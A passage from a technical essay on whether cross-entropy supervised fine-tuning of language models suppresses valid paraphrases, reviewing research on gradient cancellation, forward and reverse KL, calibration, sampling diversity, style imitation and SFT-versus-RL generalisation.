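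A shrinking $G$ can't be the full explanation, though, because the push at the branch token comes from the same $G$ and weakens along with it. The rest of the explanation may be that the ceiling on shared openings applies to every token that training helps, including those that gain only through similarity. Their log-probabilities level off as their probabilities approach one, while the branch token's log-probability can keep falling. The gains would therefore run out first even if both forces faded at the same rate.

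What the model learns at each stage of training may matter too. At the start, it learns from all 5,000 examples what a typical reply looks like, and a rephrasing is also a typical reply. After that, most of what remains to learn is the particular wording of each reference, and a rephrasing becomes less likely as the model learns it. Ren and Sutherland's experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the ceiling, and they could both be true.

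Early in training, SFT can make a correct paraphrase more likely, even one that departs from the reference almost from the start. Later, when the model trains on the same references again, the main effect is to make such paraphrases less likely. Liu and colleagues' description of SFT as suppressing valid paraphrases therefore fits the later epochs much better than the first few hundred updates.

It is hard to say when the probability of rephrasings would start to fall in an ordinary fine-tuning run. According to Ren, the models tested had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the datasets were small. In the runs that went on from SFT to preference training, the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a twentieth of the peak rate that OLMo 2 used for SFT. A higher rate could make the fall start earlier, and a larger and more varied dataset could delay it. The curves are also averages over 500 prompts,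 so they could hide many rephrasings whose probability kept rising, particularly those that diverge late from the reference answer.

### The total probability of correct answers

A fall in the probability of one rephrasing also doesn't show whether correct answers as a group have become less likely. Suppose a model answers 2+2 with "4" 40% of the time, "four" 20%, "The answer is 4" 20%, and a wrong answer the remaining 20%. After training on "4", those figures might be 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Both alternative wordings have lost three quarters of their probability, but the chance of a correct answer has risen from 80% to 95%. Ren and Sutherland tracked a few fixed rephrasings out of the billions a response can have, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened or correct answers as a whole became rarer.

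In their work on larger models, Wang and colleagues measured suppression for single tokens, but they also had each model write 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems and calculated the share that reached the right answer. This share estimates the combined probability of all correct solutions, however worded, at the sampling settings they used.

After ordinary SFT on UltraFeedback, the share rose from 34.6% to 38.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 8.6% to 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 69.5% to 45.2% for Qwen3-14B. The comparison is imperfect because the base models received differently formatted prompts and UltraFeedback isn't a mathematics dataset. The large drop may therefore reflect a loss of mathematical skill more than a loss of alternative wordings. Fine-tuning suppressed some plausible tokens in all three models, yet the share still rose in two of them.

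## When the penalty is too large

Liu and colleagues don't specify how probable a paraphrase should be. It could be as probable as reference writers are likely to use it, as probable as every other valid wording, or as probable as it was after pretraining. These standards often conflict. Training with the SFT loss can meet the first standard exactly if the model sees enough responses, but SFT datasets rarely contain enough.

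### Three standards

Suppose many competent writers explain why ice floats, and everyone who begins with "Ice floats" continues with "because", "since" or "as", all of which are correct.

| Word after "Ice floats" | Share of writers | Equal shares | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| since | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| as | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

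Fine-tuning has cut the probability of "since" in half, from 0.30 to 0.15. The new probability exactly matches how often the writers use the word, but it is less than half of what "since" would get if the valid wordings shared the probability equally. A model that kept "since" at 0.30 would show no penalty relative to the pretrained model, but it would use the word twice as often as the writers do.

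Giving every valid response the same probability is hard to defend. A model that did this for the billions of translations in Dreyer and Marcu's networks would almost never produce the few phrasings that most translators choose. Equal probabilities for responses also don't imply equal probabilities for tokens. If 3,000 valid answers continue with "because" and 1,000 with "since", weighting the answers equally gives "because" a probability of 0.75.

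A more defensible version is that it doesn't matter which valid wording the model uses. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, take this view of question answering. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, word choice or punctuation, and any of them earns full marks. They therefore score a model by the total probability it gives to correct responses. By that measure, always writing "because" doesn't lower a model's score. The earlier 2+2 example counts as a pure gain, because training made a correct answer more likely. Making a paraphrase less likely is a fault only if its lost probability goes to wrong answers.

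The pretrained distribution can't be the standard for everything, because SFT exists to change it. For example, a base model may follow a question about France with a question about Germany instead of an answer, and SFT should change that. The standard makes more sense for choices that the developer has no reason to change, such as "because" or "since", and in subjects the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* reports the average probability that base models gave to the training tokens. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.50 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on a type of text puzzle that pretraining data don't contain. Overriding the model's preferences could do damage in mathematics, but training on the puzzles is meant to override them.

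*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for single tokens. A reference token with a low probability may be something the model needs to learn, or it may conflict with a confident prediction that was already sound. The usual loss corrects the model equally strongly in both cases, which is useful for teaching unfamiliar facts but wasteful when the model only gave a higher probability to another good word.

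The pretrained distribution isn't the best one attainable either. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training (all the steps after pretraining) narrows the range of valid outputs and makes models worse at matching a desired distribution. But models trained with the paper's own method matched such distributions better than the pretrained models did. Post-training usually includes preference or reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so these results don't show how much of the narrowing comes from the SFT loss.

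### How opposing examples cancel

The best defence of the loss is that it should be judged over many examples rather than one. As *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out, a demonstration shows that one answer is correct but not whether others are. But it does give some information about how often writers use each wording, since its writer chose this one over the others. Examples from writers who prefer "since" are also in the training data, and they raise that word's logit.

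Let $q(v)$ be the share of responses in which token $v$ comes next after a given context. The derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is $p(v) - 1$ in that share of the examples, where $v$ is the reference token, and $p(v)$ in the rest. The average is

$$q(v)\,(p(v) - 1) + (1 - q(v))\,p(v) = p(v) - q(v).$$

The average change to a wording's logit is zero when the model's probability for that wording equals its frequency in the data. Suppose writers use a wording half the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.5. With steps of size 1, half the examples raise its logit by 0.5 and the other half lower it by 0.5, so the changes cancel. If the model gave it only 0.3, the increases would be 0.7 and the decreases 0.3, for an average change of +0.2. At 0.8, the average would be −0.3. On average, the updates move the model's probability toward the wording's actual frequency.

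Over many responses, the loss separates paraphrases from errors, even though no single example does. Some writers use "since", so training regularly raises its probability. Training rarely raises the probability of "more dense", because few competent writers make that mistake. Responses that use "since" also directly train the predictions that follow it, which a reference with "because" does not.

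Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by reporting the true probabilities. If writers use two wordings equally often, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 1.20 for a model that gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1.

Developers don't need to collect every wording. If they draw one reference at random from what writers would produce, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the full distribution, which means it is right on average even though any one draw is off. Using one response per prompt therefore gives a small sample but doesn't in itself introduce bias.

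Pretrained models offer some evidence that this works at scale. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models have remarkably accurate confidence in the meaning of their answers to open-ended questions, even though the training loss is computed only on tokens. The paper explains this with a theory that links calibration to how close a model is to minimising its loss.

### A test on translation models

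Before SFT on chat data became common, researchers studied this question in machine translation, where a model also usually sees one reference per input. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) tested whether models trained with cross-entropy reproduce the variety in their data.

One of their experiments closely resembles the half-and-half example. They picked ten words in the target language, replaced every occurrence in the training data with one of two artificial variants, mixed at a chosen rate, and trained a new model. At every rate they tried, translations sampled from the model used the two variants in close to the same proportions as the training data. Beam search, which looks for the most probable translation instead of sampling one, exaggerated whichever variant was more common. The way a system picks its output can therefore make it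 keep repeating one wording even when the model's probabilities are right.

They also found an English sentence, about a president cutting off a speaker, that had 798 French translations in the training data, 36 of them distinct. The model's probabilities for those translations closely matched their frequencies.

For whole translations, however, the models made the opposite error to the one Liu and colleagues describe, spreading probability over too many sequences. Ott and colleagues measured how much two translations of the same sentence overlap, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared words and phrases. Two independent human translations into French scored 44.5 on average, and two samples from the model scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. The models' translations therefore varied more than people's did.

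Ott and colleagues suspect that this kind of network can't concentrate probability on a few exact sequences without giving some to similar ones, but they didn't test this. The training data may also be part of the cause. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of its "translations" were largely copies of the source sentence, and others were incomplete, whereas the human comparison used careful translations.

These models had also learned in favourable conditions. The French model trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 2.56 on unseen translations and 2.54 on those it had trained on, so it had hardly memorised anything.

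### Why examples rarely cancel in fine-tuning

The opposing pushes cancel exactly only if they share the same context, meaning the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. With one response per prompt, each context normally appears once in the dataset, so the frequency $q$ at that position is one-hot and no other example in that context opposes the push toward the reference token.

Collecting more responses to each prompt helps mostly with the early choices in a response. Suppose 100 people answer the same prompt, and their answers split evenly at each of a series of two-way choices. Each branch has about 50 responses after one choice, 12 or 13 after three, and fewer than one on average after seven. From then on, nearly every response has a context that no other response shares, so the target is one-hot again.

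Repeated epochs weaken the defence further. The gradient is unbiased when the reference is a fresh draw, independent of the model. In a second epoch, the model trains on the same references after it has already moved toward them. If a dataset happens to pair a prompt with an unusual wording, ten epochs reinforce that wording ten times instead of averaging it out.

The remaining cancellation is between different prompts, through the weights they share. Suppose one reference explains why ice floats with "because" and another explains why boats float with "since". For each prompt, let the gap between the scores of "because" and "since" be the sum of a number that both prompts share and a number specific to that prompt. All these numbers start at zero, so each word starts with a probability of 0.5.

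The ice example pushes the shared number up by 0.5 and the boat example pushes it down by 0.5, so it doesn't change. The prompt-specific numbers also move by 0.5, one up and one down, but the other example doesn't push them back. After ten steps of size 1, the model gives each prompt's reference word a probability of about 0.91. For a new prompt, where only the shared number counts, it still gives each word 0.5.

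A real network has some parameters that are shared across prompts and others that are mostly specific to a few. Ren and Sutherland's kernel captures this balance by measuring how much training at one position changes the logits at another. A small model trained on a large dataset mainly learns what prompts have in common, so opposing examples mostly push the same parameters in opposite directions. A large model trained repeatedly on a few thousand examples can fit each one separately.

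In the example, the average probability of "because" across the two training prompts is still exactly 0.5, although the model now gives nearly all the probability to one word on each prompt. Correct overall word frequencies, such as those in Ott and colleagues' replacement experiment, therefore can't rule out a collapse on individual prompts. A collapse on the training prompts also doesn't prove that the model's wording has become less varied on other prompts, since the new prompt was unaffected.

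Li and colleagues object to the loss but accept part of this defence. They think ignoring alternatives is less of a problem in pretraining, where data are plentiful, than in SFT.

Learning theory supports the distinction. Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions about where references come from. The first is that the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers belongs to a small set of possibilities. Maximising likelihood, as SFT does, then works well. The second is that only the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small set, and demonstrators may choose among correct answers however they like. Maximising likelihood can then fail to learn, while a different method they propose succeeds. A demonstrator who chooses freely could favour any mixture of the correct answers to each prompt, and a single response isn't enough to identify the mixture.

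These are worst-case results, and real writers are much more predictable. People who write "because" in one answer tend to write it in others, which gives a model a pattern to generalise from. Still, small preferences take a lot of data to detect. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) analyses a prompt with two possible responses, only one of them correct, and a demonstrator who slightly favours the correct one. If a learner must return a single response, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the demonstrator favours the correct response, so halving the margin quadruples the number. A learner that may return both avoids this requirement because it doesn't have to identify the better one. This is a practical reason not to suppress alternatives early, at least for systems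 that generate several answers and can pick the best.

### Spreading and collapsing

Some researchers blame cross-entropy for spreading probability too widely, as in translation, and others for concentrating it too much, as in SFT. Both can happen under the same loss. The explanation starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

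The forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, takes the data distribution $q$ first and the model $p$ second. The average cross-entropy loss equals this divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so SFT minimises forward KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. Both are zero when the distributions match, but they rank imperfect models differently.

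Suppose writers use each of two valid wordings 49.5% of the time and make an error the remaining 1%. One model spreads its probability too widely, and another puts nearly all of its probability on a single wording.

| | Valid wording A | Valid wording B | Error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
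| Collapsed model | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 0.59 |

Forward KL weights each outcome by how often it occurs in the data, so it penalises the collapsed model heavily for almost ruling out wording B and penalises the 30% error rate much less. Reverse KL weights outcomes by how often the model would produce them, so it penalises the errors heavily and the missing wording only slightly. Cross-entropy will therefore tend to favour the spread-out model when a network has plentiful training data but can't match them exactly, which fits Ott and colleagues' results.

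Collapse happens with a different target $q$, one built from a single reference per context. This $q$ is one-hot, so the loss is lowest when the model is one-hot too. Forward KL still penalises the model for failing to cover the data, but the data contain only one output for each context. Whether the loss spreads or collapses the model's distribution depends on how varied the data are in each context and how closely the network can fit them.

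Reversing the divergence wouldn't help by itself, because reverse KL is also lowest when the model copies the one-hot target. Li and colleagues note that, with discrete tokens, the two directions lead to the same solution if training estimates them properly. They lead to different solutions once the objective also rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. After three epochs on UltraFeedback, the output entropy of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM, their method, which rewards entropy. The objective therefore affects how narrow a model becomes, but without an entropy figure for the people or models that wrote the references, the comparison doesn't show which result is closer to theirs.

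### Calibration after fine-tuning

If SFT made models match the frequencies in their data, their confidence should also be accurate on new prompts. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and a perfect score is zero.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction-tuned models were visibly more overconfident than their pretrained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The calibration error depended strongly on the model and the data. Llama-3-8B had an error of 0.113 after supervised fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset and 0.038 after supervised fine-tuning on OpenHermes. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had an error of about 0.34 to 0.35 with every dataset.

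Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability away from the reference token, reduced these errors with almost no change in accuracy. For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on the Tulu 3 data, the error fell from 0.050 to 0.012. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports lower errors with smoothing for every combination of model and dataset tested. This fits the idea that one-hot targets cause some of the overconfidence. However, Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of variety in the model's internal features, which matters when the test tasks differ from the training data.

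*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports the opposite result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks and tested it on the same tasks. SFT cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and DPO, which train on rewards or preferences, cut it only to 0.135 and 0.117 with the same data. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which they blame for its overconfidence, so SFT had a lot of miscalibration to correct.

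The two results are compatible. Xie, Liu and Yao measured the probability of a class label, or of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its own answer was correct. Thousands of training prompts share those few labels, so examples that lower the probability of "Yes" regularly counter those that raise it, and the test prompts resemble the training prompts. A proper scoring rule should work under these conditions. Huang and colleagues trained on general instruction data and tested on something else. The wording of a long response meets these conditions even less well, because almost no two examples share a context.

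The length of training also affects calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares confidence before and after SFT in 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, and finds large differences in how SFT affects calibration. In runs of ten epochs, the paper's calibration score fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. A single measurement after training may therefore reflect when the developers stopped as much as the effect of SFT in general.

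None of these studies measures wording directly. A model that always writes "because" can have perfectly accurate confidence in its facts.

### More training, fewer answers

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, show how overconfidence hurts performance when a system can try a problem many times. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 mathematics problems, with only the final answer as the reference, and tested it on 500 others. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model answered correctly in at least one sample.

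| Epochs of SFT | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

More training made the model better at answering correctly on the first try but much worse at finding the answer over many tries. Chen and colleagues use two imaginary models and two problems to explain how this can happen. The first model gives a probability of 100% to the right answer on one problem and to a wrong answer on the other, so it solves only one of them, however many attempts it gets. The second gives the right answer to each problem a probability of 10%, so it does badly with one attempt but solves both with enough attempts.

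The fine-tuned model was becoming more like the first of these. With each epoch it gave its most likely answers to the test problems a higher probability, and by the end only a small share of its high-confidence answers were correct. Repetition wasn't the only cause. Late in the first epoch, Chen and colleagues calculated that a further training step on the easiest problems the model hadn't yet seen would already reduce success over 256 samples.

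In the example with ice and boats, the model came to give one word most of the probability on each training prompt, but still split it between words on a new prompt. In this experiment, the narrowing carried over to new problems. But the suppressed alternatives were different final answers rather than different wordings of the same answer, so the experiment shows that the penalty was too large when judged by accuracy and only suggests that it is too large for paraphrases.

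The effect was also much weaker when the references included worked solutions. Success over 64 samples rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a change within the margin of error. The model's confidence in its top final answers rose less than with bare answers. Most SFT responses are closer in form to a worked solution than to a bare number, so the weaker effect is probably more representative of ordinary fine-tuning.

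## What instruction tuning memorises about wording

Surface-form overfitting means learning details of the training responses' wording that don't carry over to new prompts. A model can learn the style of those responses without overfitting. If every response in a dataset explains causes with "because", a model that writes "because" on new prompts has learned a real regularity. A model overfits when it learns that one prompt takes "because" and another takes "since", when the choice depended only on who wrote each reference. In the example with ice and boats, the number that both prompts shared held what carried over, and the prompt-specific numbers held the rest.

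Liu and colleagues say that fitting a single reference can lead a model to memorise specific samples. The papers they cite for this include *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) and *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Both papers found failures after fine-tuning, but such failures can have several causes, and each cause needs its own test.

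| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Surface-form overfitting | The references keep gaining probability after responses to new prompts, each scored in several wordings, have stopped gaining |
| Verbatim recall | Given a training prompt, the model writes a near copy of the reference |
| Imitation of style | Responses to new prompts match the training responses in length, layout and tone |
| Dependence on a prompt template | Accuracy falls when a part of the prompt that never varied in training changes |
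| Loss of output variety | Repeated samples for the same prompt become more alike |
| Forgetting | Scores fall on tasks that the training data don't cover |

These effects can occur together, but none implies the others. A model could recite its training responses and still answer new prompts well and in varied words. In Ren and Sutherland's curves, references kept gaining probability while rephrasings lost it, which is close to evidence of surface-form overfitting. But the rephrasings were of answers to training prompts, so the curves don't show how the model's wording changed on new prompts.

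### Separating wording from meaning

When a model's outputs become less varied, they may have converged on one wording or on one answer. Semantic entropy distinguishes these cases. A program samples several responses to a prompt and groups those that mean the same thing, typically by asking a second model whether each response implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups' total probabilities, ignoring how the probability is divided within each group.

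If $Y$ is the response and $M$ its meaning, and every response has exactly one meaning, then

$$H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y \mid M).$$

The left side is the ordinary entropy over responses. $H(M)$ is the semantic entropy, and $H(Y \mid M)$ is the average uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is fixed. Consider two models that answer the question about the capital of France:

| | Model A | Model B |
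|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "Lyon" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "It's Lyon" | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Entropy over responses | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of wording given meaning | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Both models have the same ordinary entropy. Model A puts nearly all its probability on one answer, spread over different ways of wording it, while model B sticks to one sentence pattern and spreads its probability over different cities.

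If SFT suppresses paraphrases, it lowers the entropy of wording given meaning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with bare final answers, nearly all the alternatives were different answers, so training instead lowered the semantic entropy, which is the entropy over meanings. The output entropies that Li and colleagues reported for cross-entropy and GEM combine both kinds of entropy.

Semantic entropy works best for short answers. Two long explanations may agree on nine points and differ on a tenth, and someone must then judge whether they belong in one group. Low entropy of wording also does not prove a fault, since competent writers may nearly all choose the same words.

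### Style carries over to new prompts

The early studies of instruction tuning, from 2023 and 2024, were mostly about style. The models they used are now several generations old, but the measurements are still among the most direct.

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They trained for one epoch, so the models saw each response only once. They then compared the models' outputs with ChatGPT's and, as a rough upper limit, compared ChatGPT's outputs with a second sample from ChatGPT.

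| Similarity to a ChatGPT response | LLaMA before tuning | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The tuned model used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. On 255 prompts from outside the training data, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But tuning lowered scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, from 17 to 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 15 for the 13-billion-parameter one, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

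Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence of memorised samples, but the style carried over to new prompts after a single pass, which is closer to learning a general pattern well. The fall in factual scores is hard to attribute to lost knowledge alone. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it exactly matches a listed one, so a model that has learned to answer conversationally will fail more often. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks.

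Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the tokens that tuning changes. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the untuned version the same preceding text and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. It ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings, and they were most common near the start of a response.

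This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. Uniform wording can narrow a model, but it can also help. Zhou and colleagues wrote many of their training responses in a uniform style because early trials suggested that a consistent format improved the model.

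But Lin, Ravichander and colleagues' ranking is of little use for measuring how much tuning suppresses paraphrases. If the top-ranked token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.99, the token counts as unchanged, even though its alternatives have lost nearly all their probability. The untuned model also predicted each token after text that the tuned model had written. Once a response has opened with "Thank you for asking! The", both models may predict similar continuations. As with branch tokens, changing a few choices can lead to a different response.

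In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) applied the same ranking to models they had tuned themselves, usually for three epochs. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added matrices. LoRA mainly changed the tokens that open sentences, while full fine-tuning changed tokens of every kind throughout the response.

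To find out where the changed tokens came from, Ghosh and colleagues took the outputs of a model tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset and searched the training data for their words. Of the words that began with a token outside the untuned model's top three, 81.2% appeared in the training data. This doesn't by itself show copying, because a dataset of this size contains most common English words, so the same search would find many of the words in any fluent text.

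Their study of false statements offers a better comparison, between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Experts marked phrases that were wrong or didn't answer the question, then looked for training responses that could have supplied them. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to a training example about a similar concept after full fine-tuning, and 13.9% of 500 after LoRA. Chance resemblances should be about as common in both cases, so they can't easily explain the gap. One model answered a question about the longest and shortest English words with material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

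These errors resemble what Ren and Sutherland observed in model probabilities, where the reference answer to one training prompt kept becoming more likely as a response to another. Ghosh and colleagues found the errors in text that models generated. The borrowed phrases made the answers wrong, which is stronger evidence of harm than a preference for "because" over "since" would be. But this evidence concerns misplaced content rather than wording, since a model with perfectly varied wording could still borrow a fact from the wrong example.

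In another experiment, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the detailed responses in the LIMA dataset, then tuned a model on the result. The model's answers had less depth but scored higher on factuality and helpfulness. They argue that the original data train a model to write at length even when it lacks the knowledge to do so. However, the shorter responses also contained fewer facts, so the experiment changed content as well as style.

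*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tests tuned models by restricting their wording, for example by banning commas. A model that can phrase an answer in many ways should lose little, but the tuned models switched to short answers with much less information. The paper reports a loss of 31% for the commercial model GPT-4o-mini and attributes part of instruction-tuned helpfulness to "a narrow distribution of response templates".

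We would expect this kind of damage if training had suppressed other ways of expressing the same content. But we can't conclude from it that the SFT loss is the cause, because commercial models also go through preference training, and a model may handle a ban on commas badly for other reasons, since the instruction is unusual.

### When the instructions change

Chu and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to use compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule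 applied.

| Accuracy under the new rule | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, surroundings as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, surroundings as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT lowered accuracy in all four cases, and RL raised it. The paper defines memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but its tests measure whether the model follows a different rule when the prompt states one. The SFT model went wrong on these prompts, which it could do without reproducing any training example.

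Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found out what such a model was doing instead. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts for Sokoban asked for "up", "down", "left" or "right". The test prompts kept the same puzzles but renamed the moves, for example using 1 for up. The decisive test asked for the new names but gave credit only for the old ones, which showed whether the model had chosen a good move but used its old name.

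| Training method (Qwen2.5-7B) | Original names | Numbers | Letters | Mixed symbols | Asked for new names, scored on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0 |

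The first model solved the puzzles nearly as well as before but kept answering "up" when the prompt called for "1". The names never varied in training, so the model never had to use the part of the prompt that specified them. When each training example used four random words as names and explained them in the prompt, ordinary SFT did better on the new names than RL did.

Lin, Sang and colleagues describe the remedy as prompt diversity. In Sokoban, however, varying the names of the moves also varied the reference answers, because each example used a different word for the same move. This makes the result unusually relevant to the argument about paraphrases. When the model was trained with one wording for each move, it couldn't give a correct move in other words even when asked to. Training with varied wording fixed this without changing the loss.

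The failure also grew during training. Early on, the models mostly used the names the prompt asked for, but they lost this ability as SFT continued, in runs of up to 15 epochs. However, these answers were single words from a set of four. A response of several hundred tokens gives a model much more to learn than a fixed label does, and adding written reasoning restored part of the performance on new names.

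Another reply, from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, is that RL in such comparisons learns from several responses per prompt, eight in their case, while SFT learns from one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. With one correct response per prompt, SFT did worse than RL on these tasks. Training SFT on about 39,000 correct responses, as many as RL had produced, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect responses, to match RL's total, closed the rest.

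The extra responses differed in method as well as wording. Hou and colleagues had a model label the solution methods and found 138. Many were rare, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. The result supports the complaint about training on single references, but the benefit may come mainly from other ways of solving a problem and much less from other ways of phrasing a solution.

Some of their scores also suggest that answer format matters more than it seems to. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model trained with SFT on responses from the larger Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, while the untuned model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. Guessing should give about 10%, so the scoring program probably often failed to find an answer in the form it expected. Part of the apparent failure to generalise would then be due to how the model formatted its answers.

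### What long reasoning traces teach

Developers now often fine-tune models on long reasoning traces, in which a stronger model tries approaches to a problem and corrects itself. If supervised fine-tuning mainly taught models to repeat their references, training on wrong traces should teach them wrong answers.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They automatically sorted the solutions into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones, then trained separate models on the two sets. On mathematics benchmarks, models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions. Untuned models already solve some problems, so it is fairer to compare how much each set improved accuracy. Training on incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that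 training on correct solutions did.

The models trained on incorrect solutions even improved on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose by 21.5 percentage points to 34.6% on problems where every reference it had seen ended in a wrong answer. With correct references, it reached 36.4%. A model that had memorised its references would have done much worse after training on incorrect ones.

Yu and colleagues conclude that these traces teach a way of working more than a set of facts. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found something similar with traces from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. Training on them raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Hardly any of the wording in an arithmetic game could help directly with a science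 question. But Ren, Wang and colleagues report that weaker models gained little from the same kind of data and may have copied the length of the traces without the useful habits.

Neither study tested the case that should be worst for paraphrases, in which a single text dominates. Yu and colleagues' incorrect set averaged between eight and nine responses per problem, probably with a variety of wrong answers. They also found that 500 problems worked about as well as 16,000, but they sampled 128 solutions to each of the 500 and only four to each of the 16,000, so the total number of different texts stayed similar.

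### Validation loss and the quality of answers

Developers usually detect overfitting with a validation loss, the NLL of references held out of training. The usual advice is to stop training when this loss starts to rise, but some of the first instruction-tuned models were better when trained past that point.

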